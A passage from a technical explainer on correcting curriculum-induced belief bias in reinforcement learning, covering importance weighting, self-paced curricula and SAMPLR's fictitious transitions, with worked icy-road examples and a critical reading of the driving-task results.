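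In another version, a rare event occurred only when two simulator settings were triggered together, and two other settings made the car slip or jitter. OFFER was not given the combination that mattered, but it raised the probability of both triggers. Its settings for slipping and jittering varied from run to run.

Ciosek and Whiteson proved that, under standard conditions, the policy converges to a local optimum for the true distribution as long as the sampler gives every outcome some probability. A poor sampler only slows learning. The proof requires exact weights, so it does not cover clipping or a badly estimated P. Jiang and colleagues point out that OFFER maximizes expected return, not robustness on every level. Weighted training makes the signal from ice less noisy, but its expected gradient is the same as that of domain randomization over the true distribution, so it does not make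 ice count for more in the objective.

Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *FIRE*, applied weighting to computer networks in which small servers near users occasionally fail. Their agent decides where to run a user's service and whether to keep a backup on another server. The simulator raises the failure rate, within fixed limits, according to how much failures contribute to expected cost, and the algorithm weights each step by the ratio of true to simulated probability. The limits keep the weights bounded without clipping. Siew and colleagues proved that the basic version converges to the optimal policy for the true failure rate, which the designer has to supply.

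Their weights do not multiply over an episode, because the simulator draws failures afresh at each step and the agent then sees whether one occurred. This would not work for a hidden value that stays fixed for the episode, since earlier observations carry evidence about it.

### Over-sampling hard cases to make an agent cautious

Some methods over-sample hazards because the designer wants a cautious agent. CeSoR, the method in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, maximizes conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst episodes. Its sampler searches for conditions that lead to low returns, and weights in the policy update correct for the over-sampling. One episode in five comes from the original distribution, so the agent still trains on all conditions.

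In one of CeSoR's tests, a car follows an erratic driver for 30 seconds. The leading driver chooses a manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds, with a 0.002 probability of an emergency brake, so about 4% of episodes contain one. On the worst 1% of episodes, CeSoR's cost was 28% lower than the baselines'. Its car kept a longer distance and used the accelerator and brake less often. Apart from the effect of clipping, the weights correct the frequency of emergency braking, so this caution comes from an objective that counts only the worst episodes.

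*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to agents that must infer a hidden task from their history. Its method, RoML, uses importance weights when updating the sampler but not when updating the policy, so the policy trains on the skewed distribution by design. In one environment, the agent can take a short route over a bridge that rain makes slippery or a longer, safer route, but it isn't told how hard it is raining. The standard agent tried the short route and occasionally fell, while RoML's agent took the long one.

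RoML also raised the average return on the worst 5% of tasks in all 18 of its robot-control comparisons. For a simulated cheetah of unknown mass, that average rose from 1,072 to 1,259. The average over all tasks improved in only five of the 18 comparisons. RoML thus suits a designer who wants protection against hard tasks, but it does not correct the odds a student assigns to the hidden parameters, as maximizing average return would require.

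### Curricula that end at a stated target

Self-paced curricula start with tasks on which the student does well and then move towards a distribution that the designer chooses. Klink, Abdulsamad and colleagues (2021), in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Self-Paced Learning with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, optimize the policy and the curriculum together. With the true distribution as the target, their objective is

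max over π and P of: Σ_θ P(θ) · V_θ(π) − α · D(P ‖ P̄)

subject to D(P ‖ P_old) ≤ ε

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P ‖ P̄) = Σ_θ P(θ) · log[P(θ)/P̄(θ)], which is zero when the two distributions are equal. The first term favours levels with high returns, and the second pulls the curriculum towards the target with strength α. The constraint limits how far the curriculum can move in one update. Klink and colleagues keep α at zero for a set number of updates, then choose α so that the penalty is a fixed proportion of the average return. This makes α grow as the curriculum approaches the target.

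Their policy receives the task's parameters as input, so it has no need to guess them from the frequencies in training. If the parameters are hidden, the student learns the odds of whatever distribution it is training on at the time. For a fixed student and no limit on step size, the best curriculum is

P(θ) ∝ P̄(θ) · exp(V_θ(π)/α)

This makes hard levels rarer than they are in deployment. Suppose 30% of real roads are icy, so driving slowly is best, but the student drives fast and earns −40 on ice. The curriculum contains only 0.3% ice at α = 10 and 3.4% at α = 20. Driving fast remains the best policy on this curriculum until α reaches about 32, where the ice rate passes 8.3%. Once the student slows down, it loses much less reward on ice, and the curriculum jumps to about 29% ice. If training stops before that point, the student will drive fast in deployment and earn −5 per drive instead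 of 5.4.

The penalty also does little to stop a curriculum from dropping a rare hazard. If 5% of real roads are icy, a curriculum with no ice has a divergence of only log(1/0.95), or about 0.05. *Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Sahraei Ardakani and Song, 2026) uses the divergence in the other direction, D(P̄ ‖ P), which is infinite if the curriculum drops anything the target includes.

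Sahraei Ardakani and Song's method describes the curriculum as a Gaussian distribution over continuous parameters, such as friction, and updates it by formula instead of running a separate optimization each time. The curriculum moves towards tasks with higher returns while the student's average return is below a threshold, and towards the target when it is above. They report that the method matched or outperformed existing curricula, especially when the parameters were hidden. They also prove that the curriculum converges to the target, provided the student can meet the threshold.

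Hidden parameters can make that condition fail. At a true ice rate of 30%, a car that cannot see the ice can earn at most 5.4 on average, while a driver who knew where the ice was would earn 8.2. A designer who looked only at the 8.2 might set the threshold at 7. The curriculum would then stop at an ice rate of 6%, the highest rate at which the car can earn 7, and because the car earns that by driving fast, it would never learn to slow down. The designer should base the threshold on what a student without the hidden information can achieve.

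A curriculum can also steer toward a target other than the true distribution. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to withstand the worst case among simulators that differ from a reference simulator by up to a set amount. The curriculum gradually raises this amount to a maximum the designer chooses, and slows down when extra robustness greatly reduces the agent's return. Average return under disturbances was 24.1% higher than with fixed or hand-designed schedules. The resulting policy is prepared for the chosen maximum, which is not an estimate of how often conditions such as frozen roads occur.

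### Whether early lessons survive

A curriculum that moves from easy to hard gives little early practice on ice and ends with ice only at the true rate. A designer could instead begin with plenty of ice and reduce it later. The student may then forget how to recover from a skid, because at a 5% rate it trains on 19 dry roads for every icy one. To check for this, the designer can save a copy of the student when ice is most common and compare it with the final student, starting both just after a skid.

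Habits from the early phase can also persist for too long. A car that has learned to drive slowly must sometimes drive fast to discover that ice has become rare. In a common type of policy, the gradient for choosing between two actions is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the probability of one of them. If the car drives fast 1% of the time, it learns about 25 times more slowly than if it tried both speeds equally often. The final phase therefore needs enough time and exploration for the car to unlearn the earlier odds of ice.

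### Comparison with redrawing

| Correction | What the designer needs | Extra practice on ice | Odds during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing | Samples from P̄, and a simulator that can set hidden values separately | None, unless visible features predict ice | Correct throughout |
| Weighting | The ratio of P̄ to P for every training level | Yes, but each icy episode counts for less | Correct throughout if weights are exact |
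| Self-paced curriculum | A formula for P̄, and a schedule or threshold | Only if the curriculum starts with extra ice | Correct only at the end |

Redrawing requires the least knowledge of P̄, because it needs only samples. A designer with a log of past road conditions can replay days from it without knowing how probable each one is. Weighting is worth the extra effort when the hazard is rare, its consequences are large and only a few hidden values matter. A self-paced curriculum makes most sense when the student initially cannot learn anything from training on the true distribution.

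The three corrections also fail in different ways during training. With redrawing, the average return can rise smoothly while the return on icy roads stays flat, so the designer has to plot the two separately. With weighting, the warning signs are long stretches of little progress and sudden jumps when an episode with a large weight arrives. Clipping the weights removes the jumps without fixing the underlying problem, so the average weight, which should be close to 1, becomes a more informative sign. On the ten-section track, clipping to between 1/5 and 5 lowers the average to 0.32.

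A self-paced curriculum has stalled if its divergence from the target distribution P̄ plateaus above zero. Training return can fall while the student improves, because the levels are getting harder, or stay high because the curriculum has stopped short of the target. Regularly testing the student on levels drawn from P̄, with policy updates switched off, distinguishes these cases.

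## Correcting by training on simulated steps drawn from the true posterior

Importance weighting lets the curriculum over-sample ice, but it makes each icy episode count for less. Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, keeps those episodes at full weight. The curriculum can make icy roads common, so the car often practises mid-skid. But the car learns from each decision using a simulated outcome, drawn with the true odds given everything it has observed so far.

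Jiang and colleagues write Ū(π | τ) for the expected return of policy π after history τ when levels follow the true distribution P̄, the quantity called V̄(π | τ) earlier. SAMPLR maximizes its average over D, the distribution of histories that occur in training:

Ū_D(π) = E_{τ∼D}[Ū(π | τ)]

If the teacher sampled levels from P̄, this would be the ordinary expected return. A curriculum changes D, and therefore the weight given to each history, but the probabilities inside Ū(π | τ) stay correct.

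In the icy road example with a thermometer, half of the training roads are icy, compared with 5% of real ones. The last two columns give each speed's average return in the simulated outcomes that SAMPLR uses.

| Reading | Share of training episodes | Chance of ice in the episode | Chance of ice in the simulated outcome | Drive fast | Drive slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 50% | 80% | 17.4% | 1.3 | 5.7 |
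| Warm | 50% | 20% | 1.3% | 9.4 | 6.0 |

The student learns to slow down only after a cold reading, which is the best policy for real roads. The curriculum still raises the share of episodes with cold readings from 23% to 50%. The designer never has to calculate how often the curriculum samples each level. Importance weights require this calculation, which is hard with a replay buffer.

### One time step

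SAMPLR uses two copies of the simulator. The main one runs the level that PLR⊥ chose, and the other, which Jiang and colleagues call the fictitious simulator, produces the outcomes the agent learns from. In the driving task, each time step works as follows.

1. Copy the physical state of the main simulator, such as the car's position and speed, into the fictitious one.
2. Draw hidden parameters from the true posterior P̄(θ′ | τ) and install them in the fictitious simulator.
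3. Let the student choose an action. Black ice is invisible, so both simulators look the same to the student.
4. Take the action in the fictitious simulator and record the reward r′ₜ and next state s′ₜ₊₁. Together they make up a fictitious transition.
5. Compute the temporal-difference error from the fictitious transition.
6. Take the same action in the main simulator and continue the episode from there.

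The first two steps are a special case of a belief model, which gives the probability of each current state given the history:

B(sₜ | τ) = Σ_θ′ P̄(sₜ | τ, θ′) · P̄(θ′ | τ)

Copying the physical state into the fictitious simulator works if the student's history reveals that state. If a hidden value had already changed the state in a way the student could not notice, such as by wearing down the tyres, the copied state would reflect the curriculum's odds for that value. The designer would then have to draw the tyre wear from the belief model too.

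The error in step 5 is

δₜ = r′ₜ + γV(s′ₜ₊₁) − V(s′ₜ)

where V is the student's value estimate. This is the standard form, as in Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. The 2022 paper prints r′ₜ + V(s′ₜ) − V(s′ₜ₊₁) instead, which omits the discount and reverses the two values, and Jiang repeats that version in the thesis. Suppose a step earns no reward but takes the car from a position worth 6 to one worth 8. Ignoring the discount, the standard error is +2, so the action becomes more likely. The printed formula gives −2 and would teach the car to avoid better positions. It is presumably a misprint, since the agents did learn to drive.

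The student gets most of the extra practice after it has driven onto ice. Ice is rare, so as the car approaches an icy tile in the main simulator, the fictitious simulator usually has a dry tile there. The student therefore doesn't learn to brake on every clear road. But once the car has slid onto the ice, the fictitious simulator copies its motion and keeps the tile under it icy. The student then trains on handling skids much more often than it would if ice appeared at the true rate.

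PLR⊥ chooses levels as usual, but scores them using fictitious transitions. New levels need comparable scores before they can enter the buffer, so the fictitious simulator has to run on them too.

### The posterior for ice

In the driving task, each track has an ice rate q, and each of its tiles is icy with probability q, independently of the others. The true distribution of q is Beta(1, 15). A Beta(α, β) distribution describes an unknown proportion between 0 and 1 and has mean α/(α + β), so the average ice rate is 1/16, or 6.25%.

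The Beta distribution is convenient because updating it only requires counting. After N₊ icy tiles and N₋ dry ones, the posterior is

Beta(α + N₊, β + N₋)

Suppose the car has crossed 20 tiles, 5 of them icy. The posterior is Beta(6, 30), with a mean of 6/36, or 16.7%. To create a fictitious level, the algorithm draws an ice rate from this posterior and redraws the ice on every tile the car has not yet visited.

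The calculation does not use the ice rate of the level in the main simulator. If the teacher replays a track that is half ice, and the car has met 10 icy tiles in its first 20, the next tile in the fictitious simulator is icy with probability 11/36, or 31%. This is the right belief for a driver who meets that much ice on a real road, because most roads have little ice and an icy first stretch is partly due to chance.

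The prior matters even after 20 tiles. The table compares the true prior with a uniform one, Beta(1, 1), which treats every ice rate as equally likely.

| Icy tiles in the first 20 | Chance that the next is icy, true prior | Chance that the next is icy, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 5.6% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.6% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 27.3% |

If each tile had the returns used earlier for a stretch of road, driving slowly would be better when the chance of ice was above 8.3%. A car with the true prior would slow down after seeing three icy tiles in 20, while a car with the uniform prior would slow down after seeing one. A designer who chose the uniform prior for lack of better information would therefore train an overcautious car, even if the rest of SAMPLR worked correctly.

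### The source of the idea in Off-Belief Learning

The idea of fictitious transitions comes from research on cooperation between agents. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) studied Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and give each other limited hints. Agents that train together invent private conventions. For example, they may hint that a card is green only when it is safe to play, so that "green" comes to mean "play this". An agent from another training run does not know the convention and misreads the hint.

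Off-Belief Learning prevents this by changing how an agent interprets the past. The agent learns a policy π₁ on the assumption that a fixed policy π₀ took all past actions and that π₁ will take all future ones. Its value after a player's history τⁱ is

V^{π₀→π₁}(τⁱ) = E_{τ∼B_{π₀}(τⁱ)}[V^{π₁}(τ)]

Here τ is the full course of the game, including the cards that the player cannot see, and B_{π₀} is the probability of each τ if everyone had followed π₀. If π₀ acts at random, a partner's choice of hint carries no information about the partner's reasons, but the player still knows that the green card is green because the rules guarantee it. Hu and colleagues proved that a random π₀ leads to the best policy that relies only on such factual information.

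A small game illustrates the difference. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They share a reward of 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light, which has no fixed meaning, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. She can also end the game for a reward of 1. Agents trained together used the light as a code. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from different training runs, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest −10, depending on whether their codes matched. Off-Belief agents removed the barrier and scored 5 with any partner.

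The same approach worked in Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25. First-level Off-Belief agents averaged 20.9 with copies of themselves and almost the same with agents from other training runs. Agents trained with an earlier method and a different network averaged 24.0 with copies of themselves but only 2.5 with agents from other runs.

Jiang and colleagues treat the teacher as a partner who makes all its moves before the episode begins, by choosing the level. A student that expects ice because its teacher often chooses icy roads has learned something like a private convention, which is useless once the teacher is gone. SAMPLR prevents this by assuming that the teacher drew the hidden parameters from P̄. Here P̄ takes the place of π₀, so a uniformly random π₀ would not work, because it would correspond to the uniform prior in the ice table.

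Hu and colleagues also describe a version of Off-Belief Learning that corresponds to redrawing hidden parameters at the start of each episode. In this version, π₀ actually plays up to some point in the game, and the agent learns only from the move made there. This gives the right beliefs without a belief model, but π₀ may almost never reach the situations that matter for π₁. Similarly, an agent trained with redrawn parameters may almost never skid. In both cases, a belief model lets the agent learn from situations that would otherwise be rare.

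### What the theorems guarantee

According to Remark 1, the basic result in the 2022 paper, a policy that maximizes Ū_D also maximizes Ū(π | τ) after every history τ that occurs in training. The proof relies on the policy being able to choose separately after each history. Making a history ten times as common multiplies its contribution to the total by ten but doesn't change the best choice after it.

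This holds exactly only for a perfect student. If the student is within ε of the best average, its loss after a history that makes up a share d of training can be as large as ε/d. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the history is a skid. The student could lose up to 10 after each skid if skids make up 1% of training histories, but at most 0.2 if the curriculum raises their share to 50%. The curriculum improves the guarantee for rare situations without changing which decisions are best.

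Jiang and colleagues make this benefit precise with a property called robust ε-Bayes optimality. Let Ū_θ(π) be the average of Ū(π | τ) over the histories that policy π meets on level θ. A policy π̄ has the property if, for every level θ that can occur under P̄ and every other policy π′,

Ū_θ(π̄) ≥ Ū_θ(π′) − ε

Ordinary ε-Bayes optimality requires this only on average over levels. Theorem 1 states that a student has the robust property if it is within ε of the best Ū_D when D consists of its histories on the levels where its regret is highest. The proof has two steps. Let π* be the student's policy and π̄* the best policy for the true distribution. Then for any level θ,

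Ū_θ(π̄*) − Ū_θ(π*) ≤ Ū_D(π̄*) − Ū_D(π*) ≤ ε

The left-hand inequality holds because the teacher has chosen the levels with the largest gap. The right-hand inequality is the assumption that the student is within ε of the best.

The theorem guarantees good decisions given what the student knows, including in situations from rare levels, but not a good result on every level. In Ū_θ, the level determines which histories occur, while the quality of a decision after each history is averaged over all the levels that could have produced that history. In the icy-road example without a thermometer, the car has no evidence about ice when it chooses its speed, so Ū_θ is the same for icy and dry roads, at 7.5 for driving fast and 5.9 for driving slowly. Always driving fast is therefore robustly Bayes-optimal with ε = 0, even though it returns −40 on an icy road.

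This also limits the 2022 paper's claim that SAMPLR inherits PLR⊥'s property of minimizing worst-case regret. In the ordinary sense of regret, the policy that minimizes worst-case regret on this road drives fast one time in twelve, and its largest regret is 3.7. SAMPLR's policy has a regret of 44 on ice. The claim is true only if regret means the gap in Ū_θ, which we can call grounded regret.

The proof also requires the teacher to maximize grounded regret, which compares the student with the best policy that has the same information rather than with a policy made for the level. In the T-maze, if the goal is equally likely to be on either side, every way of choosing a turn has an average return of zero, so grounded regret is zero. An ordinary maze that the student cannot solve still has a regret of 0.9, so a teacher that measured grounded regret exactly would choose ordinary mazes and avoid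 the stagnation that Beukman and colleagues described.

In the driving task, SAMPLR's score is positive value loss computed from fictitious transitions, which does not behave this way. Suppose the student's value estimate at the T-junction is correctly zero. A fictitious outcome is then +1 or −1 with equal probability, and because the score sets negative totals to zero, it averages about 0.5. In a maze the student never solves and expects never to solve, every error is zero and so is the score, so the teacher would again prefer T-mazes.

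Jiang acknowledges that this score can stay positive for an optimal student, and *Return Dispersion as an Estimator of Learning Potential for Prioritized Level Replay* notes that value losses can grow without limit as rewards become noisier. A possible remedy is to draw several fictitious outcomes after the same history and average their errors before removing negative values. With four draws at the junction, the score falls from 0.5 to 0.19, but this requires four times as much computation from the fictitious simulator.

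The proof also has a gap. The left-hand side of its inequality evaluates each policy on the histories that policy would meet, while the middle expression evaluates both policies on the histories the student meets. A better driver would get into different situations, and the proof does not show why the inequality still holds when the histories differ.

Even without these problems, the guarantee would hold only at equilibrium, and only if the teacher has not dropped any class of levels that occurs in deployment.

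### Multi-step estimates along a biased episode

A single temporal-difference error covers only one step. Many algorithms, including the one Jiang and colleagues used, combine the errors from several steps to estimate the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. In their 2021 workshop abstract, they described the whole correction as aligning these advantage estimates with the true distribution. Whether fictitious transitions achieve this depends on how the errors are combined.

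The usual formula, generalized advantage estimation, is

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later errors count. In an ordinary episode with λ = 1, the later value estimates cancel, since the first error contains +γV(sₜ₊₁), the second contributes −γV(sₜ₊₁), and so on. This leaves the actual return minus V(sₜ). Schulman and colleagues point out that the estimate is therefore unbiased however inaccurate V is.

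In SAMPLR, the values do not cancel because the first error contains the value of the fictitious next state, perhaps a car on a dry road, while the second starts from the state that the main simulator reached, perhaps a car in a skid. The estimate therefore combines steps from different levels.

If V is exact, this introduces no bias, whatever the value of λ. The average of δₜ over fictitious outcomes is the true advantage of the action. Each later error adds noise but averages to zero after any history, because V is by definition what the student can expect from that point on under the true odds. It therefore doesn't matter that the curriculum chose which histories came next.

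If V is wrong, the mismatch creates a bias that λ = 1 no longer removes. Suppose V is 10 too high after a skid and correct everywhere else, and the rest of the drive is worth the same whichever speed the car chose. Driving fast leads to a skid on 5% of roads in the fictitious simulator and on 50% in the main one. With γ close to 1, the bias in the estimated advantage of driving fast is as follows:

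| Method | From the first error | From the second error | Total bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMPLR, λ = 0 | 0.05 × 10 = +0.5 | none | +0.5 |
| SAMPLR, λ = 0.9 | +0.5 | −0.9 × 0.50 × 10 = −4.5 | −4.0 |
| SAMPLR, λ = 1 | +0.5 | −0.50 × 10 = −5.0 | −4.5 |
| Ordinary episode at the true ice rate, λ = 1 | +0.5 | −0.05 × 10 = −0.5 | 0 |

The second error is negative because the car does worse after the skid than V predicted. The formula attributes part of this error to the earlier decision to drive fast, and it does so as often as skids occur in the curriculum. At the true ice rate, driving fast is better than driving slowly by 1.6. But with λ = 0.9 and no such error after slow driving, driving fast would look worse by 2.4, and the car would learn to drive slowly.

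Jiang and colleagues used λ = 0.9 in the driving task, so their advantage estimates were unbiased only to the extent that the value estimates were accurate. Exact values remain consistent with the fictitious errors, so the bias should shrink if the value estimates improve, but these estimates are not guaranteed to become exact.

Hu and colleagues avoided the problem by computing each learning target entirely within the fictitious game, from an agent's move to its next turn, and then using the value estimate V. A designer can do the same in SAMPLR by setting λ to zero, but this relies more heavily on V. Alternatively, the fictitious simulator can run for several steps before the algorithm discards it. The hidden parameters then stay the same along each simulated branch, so the value estimates cancel as usual. Running every branch to the end of the episode would remove the dependence on V,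 but a 100-step episode would then take 5,050 fictitious steps instead of 100.

### When the belief model knows more than the student

Remark 1 assumes that the student can choose separately after every history, which requires memory. Jiang and colleagues gave the student in the fruit task a recurrent network, but they describe the driving network as image-processing layers followed by fully connected layers, with no recurrent part. At each step it receives a single image of the car's surroundings, with a dashboard that displays the latest action and the return. It therefore cannot keep count of the icy tiles the car has crossed, although the belief model uses that count.

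When a student cannot tell two histories apart, it learns one response for both, and the curriculum determines how much weight each history gets. Suppose half of the training episodes begin with no ice in 20 tiles and the other half with 5 icy tiles in 20. The belief model correctly gives a 2.8% chance of ice on the next tile after the clear start and 16.7% after the icy one. A student without memory learns to respond to the average chance, 9.7%. In real use, the average over all possible starts is 6.25%. With the returns used earlier for a stretch of road, the student would drive slowly when it should drive fast, even though every fictitious transition used the right posterior for its own history.

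The same thing happens if the student has a memory but its observations do not reveal what the belief model uses. The driving implementation reads from the simulator whether each visited tile had ice. The student can detect ice when it tries to brake or accelerate and nothing happens, but it may not when the car just rolls across, so its history does not contain everything in the count.

The remedy is to calculate the posterior from exactly the information the policy can use. In a driving task, this would mean giving the network a memory and counting a tile as icy or dry only when the car's motion revealed which it was. Ignoring the other tiles would be an approximation, because a smooth crossing is weak evidence that the tile is dry. To check an existing system, the designer can group training steps by the information available to the student, then compare the average chance of ice in the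 fictitious simulator with the chance on real roads given the same information.

A recurrent student complicates the implementation. To evaluate a fictitious next state, the algorithm has to copy the network's memory, update it with the fictitious observation, and then restore it before the main episode continues. Hu and colleagues could no longer compute all the targets in a single pass through a stored game, because every step had its own fictitious continuation. Instead, they computed each target during play and stored it with the game. A target can become outdated as the network changes, but training remained fairly stable because the system replaced stored games quickly.

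### What SAMPLR requires

The simulator must be able to start from any state in the middle of an episode, whereas PLR⊥ only needs it to start a chosen level from the beginning. Jiang and colleagues expect most simulators to allow this or to need only modest changes. When it is impossible, they suggest learning a model of the environment. Errors in the learned model would then affect every update.

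The designer also needs to know P̄ for the hidden parameters and to separate those parameters from the rest of the level. *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* calls the need for resets reasonable but the other two assumptions rarely practical. Its example is a cave in which plants tend to grow near the exit and lava lies deep inside. An agent can use this pattern to find its way out, but no single setting in the simulator controls it. To resample the plants correctly, the designer would have to calculate every tile's distance to the exit and know how plants are distributed at each distance.

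The algorithm must be able to sample from the posterior at every step. For independent icy tiles, counting is enough. For more complicated hidden parameters, Jiang and colleagues suggest training a network to predict them from the history, much as Hu and colleagues trained one to predict a player's hidden cards one at a time. The training data matters because a network trained on the curriculum's episodes would learn the curriculum's distribution over the parameters, and SAMPLR would then reproduce the shift it is meant to correct.

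The search episodes in PLR⊥ are one source of suitable data, because they use random levels, which in the driving task came from the true distribution. However, few of these levels have icy roads, so the predictor would be least reliable in the situations that the curriculum makes common. The designer can instead train the predictor on a fixed mix with plenty of ice and then correct its output. For a yes-or-no parameter, the designer multiplies the predicted odds by the true prior odds and divides by the prior odds in the training mix. If half the roads in the training mix are icy and the predictor gives a 20% chance of ice after a warm reading, its odds are 1 to 4. The true prior odds are 1 to 19 and the training odds are 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 1 to 76, or 1.3%, as in the thermometer example.

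The extra simulation slows training. In the driving task, five million training steps took about 42 hours with SAMPLR and 24 hours with each of the other methods, including PLR⊥ with redrawn hidden parameters. That comparison used an exact posterior and a perfect copy of the simulator. A designer who has to learn either one must also train it and check its accuracy after the rare histories that the curriculum selects.

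## Testing whether the correction worked: driving on invisible ice

Testing whether a correction worked requires having the student drive on roads whose ice rate the tester controls, because training return measures the student on the curriculum's own mix of levels. Jiang and colleagues ran such a test on SAMPLR. It is also their only experiment that compares SAMPLR with redrawing the hidden parameters, since the two methods are the same in the fruit task.

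### The driving task

The student drives a car around a closed track whose shape depends on 12 random control points. The car earns 1,000/L for each of the track's L tiles it reaches and loses 0.1 per time step, so a full lap earns 1,000 minus the time penalty. The episode ends early if the car strays too far from the track. At each step, the student receives an overhead colour image of the car's surroundings and sets the steering, throttle and brake.

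On an icy tile, friction is zero, so the car can't accelerate or brake. The image does not show the ice. Each track's ice rate comes from Beta(1, 15), the prior in SAMPLR's belief model, so the share of tracks with a rate above x is (1 − x)¹⁵. About 3.5% of tracks have an ice rate above 0.2, 0.05% have one above 0.4, and one in a million has one above 0.6.

Jiang and colleagues trained ten cars with each of four methods, for five million steps per car. The algorithm updates the policy on segments of about 125 steps. If an episode lasts about that long, each car trains for 40,000 episodes, and random sampling would put only about 19 of them on tracks with an ice rate above 0.4.

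The test used 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits, which are longer and more complex than the training tracks. The cars drove them with ice rates drawn from the true distribution and then with fixed ice rates. The table gives the mean return and standard error over the ten cars.

| Ice rate in the test | Domain randomization | PLR⊥ | PLR⊥ with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
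| True distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 0.2 | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 0.4 | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 0.6 | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 0.8 | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

### What the scores show

Naive grounding is the most useful baseline. It uses the same kind of curriculum over track shapes as PLR⊥ but keeps the ice at its true rate, so the gap between the two measures the harm from skewing that rate. The gap between naive grounding and SAMPLR measures the benefit of letting the curriculum choose the ice and then correcting for it. The standard errors below combine those in the first table.

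| Comparison | True distribution | Ice rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive grounding minus PLR⊥ | 75 ± 22 | 32 ± 54 |
| Naive grounding minus domain randomization | 37 ± 24 | −20 ± 57 |
| SAMPLR minus naive grounding | −2 ± 8 | 120 ± 41 |

Training on a skewed distribution of ice lowered the PLR⊥ cars' score by about 75 points at realistic ice rates. SAMPLR and naive grounding avoided this loss equally well, but the SAMPLR cars drove much better on heavy ice. They did so without becoming so cautious that their score fell on the true distribution.

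Testing whether a student can handle a rare hazard requires a test in which the hazard is common. Testing only on the true distribution would have hidden SAMPLR's advantage. Only 3.5% of its tracks have an ice rate above 0.2, so even a gain of 120 points on every one of them would raise the average by about 4 points, less than the standard error of the comparison.

SAMPLR's results also varied less from car to car, which matters to a designer who will train only one. At an ice rate of 0.4, the standard deviation between cars was about 35 points for SAMPLR and 123 for naive grounding.

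Jiang and colleagues report that SAMPLR's improvement is significant at p < 0.001 for ice rates of 0.4 and 0.6, and at p < 0.05 for 0.8. The table supports a weaker conclusion. A Welch t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances, gives these p-values if each trained car counts as one observation:

| Ice rate | SAMPLR against naive grounding | SAMPLR against domain randomization |
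|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.014 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.14 |

The published significance levels may come from counting tracks or episodes as separate observations. That would overstate the certainty, because all of a car's episodes depend on the same training run. The advantage on heavy ice is probably real, but ten cars per method do not establish it as firmly as p < 0.001 implies.

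The comparison also depends on whether the methods are matched on steps, policy updates or computing time. All four trained for the same number of steps, but the three based on PLR⊥ spent half their episodes searching for levels, so they made half as many policy updates as domain randomization. SAMPLR's lead over domain randomization is larger per update but smaller per hour of computing. In the 42 hours SAMPLR took per car, naive grounding could have trained for 8.75 million steps, and the experiment does not show how much of the gap between them that would have closed.

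### Why the ordinary curriculum showed too little ice

In the icy-road example that opens Jiang and colleagues' paper, the curriculum has too much ice and the car drives too slowly. But in the experiment, students saw less ice under PLR⊥ than under domain randomization or naive grounding, and they saw the most under SAMPLR.

Their explanation is that regret scales with return. A car can complete much of an ice-free track and collect a large reward, so the track can receive a high score. On a heavily iced track, the car may slide off after a few tiles with almost no reward. Tracks were scored by positive value loss, which favours dry roads when the ice is hidden from the value estimate. It was hidden here because the estimate came from the same network as the driving policy.

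A curriculum like this makes the car underestimate how common ice is, which biases it towards optimism. The direction of the bias depends on the task's rewards. If a rescue vehicle received ten times the reward for reaching someone on an icy road, its successes there would exceed expectations by more, and the same score could favour icy roads.

The experiment was also a fairly mild test of the skew. The staleness coefficient was 0.7, so about 70% of replays depended on how long ago the student had last seen a track rather than on its score. The score still determined which 500 tracks the buffer held. A more selective curriculum could have moved the ice rate further.

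SAMPLR probably favoured ice because its scores came from fictitious transitions, in which the tile ahead is usually dry. The reward lost in a skid therefore no longer lowers an icy track's score. Real skids also leave the car in unusual positions whose value the student is likely to estimate wrongly, which can raise the score.

Jiang and colleagues measured exposure to ice as the fraction of visited tiles that were icy, which may depend on driving skill as well as on the curriculum. Suppose a car drives all 300 tiles of a dry track and then slides off a track with 40% ice after 60 tiles. The average ice rate of the two tracks is 20%, but only 24 of the 360 tiles it visited, or 6.7%, were icy. If the measure pools tiles across tracks, a car that stays on icy tracks longer will appear to have had an icier curriculum. Some of SAMPLR's higher figure could therefore reflect better driving.

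The returns also don't prove that PLR⊥'s cars were optimistic. Those cars had the lowest average return in every row of the results, but a car can fail on ice because it arrived too fast or because it never learned to control a skid. Results on ice-free tracks would help separate these two causes, since driving fast is correct there and an optimistic car should lose little, but the published table doesn't include them.

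### What the experiment cannot show

Jiang and colleagues gave SAMPLR a perfect simulator and an exact posterior to separate the effect of the correction from errors in a learned model. The results therefore don't show how inaccurate a belief model can be before the advantage disappears.

The agents also lacked the memory that the theory assumes. They had no recurrent layer, and their input had only three channels, the red, green and blue of a single frame. Some driving agents without a recurrent layer make up for it by stacking several recent frames into one input.

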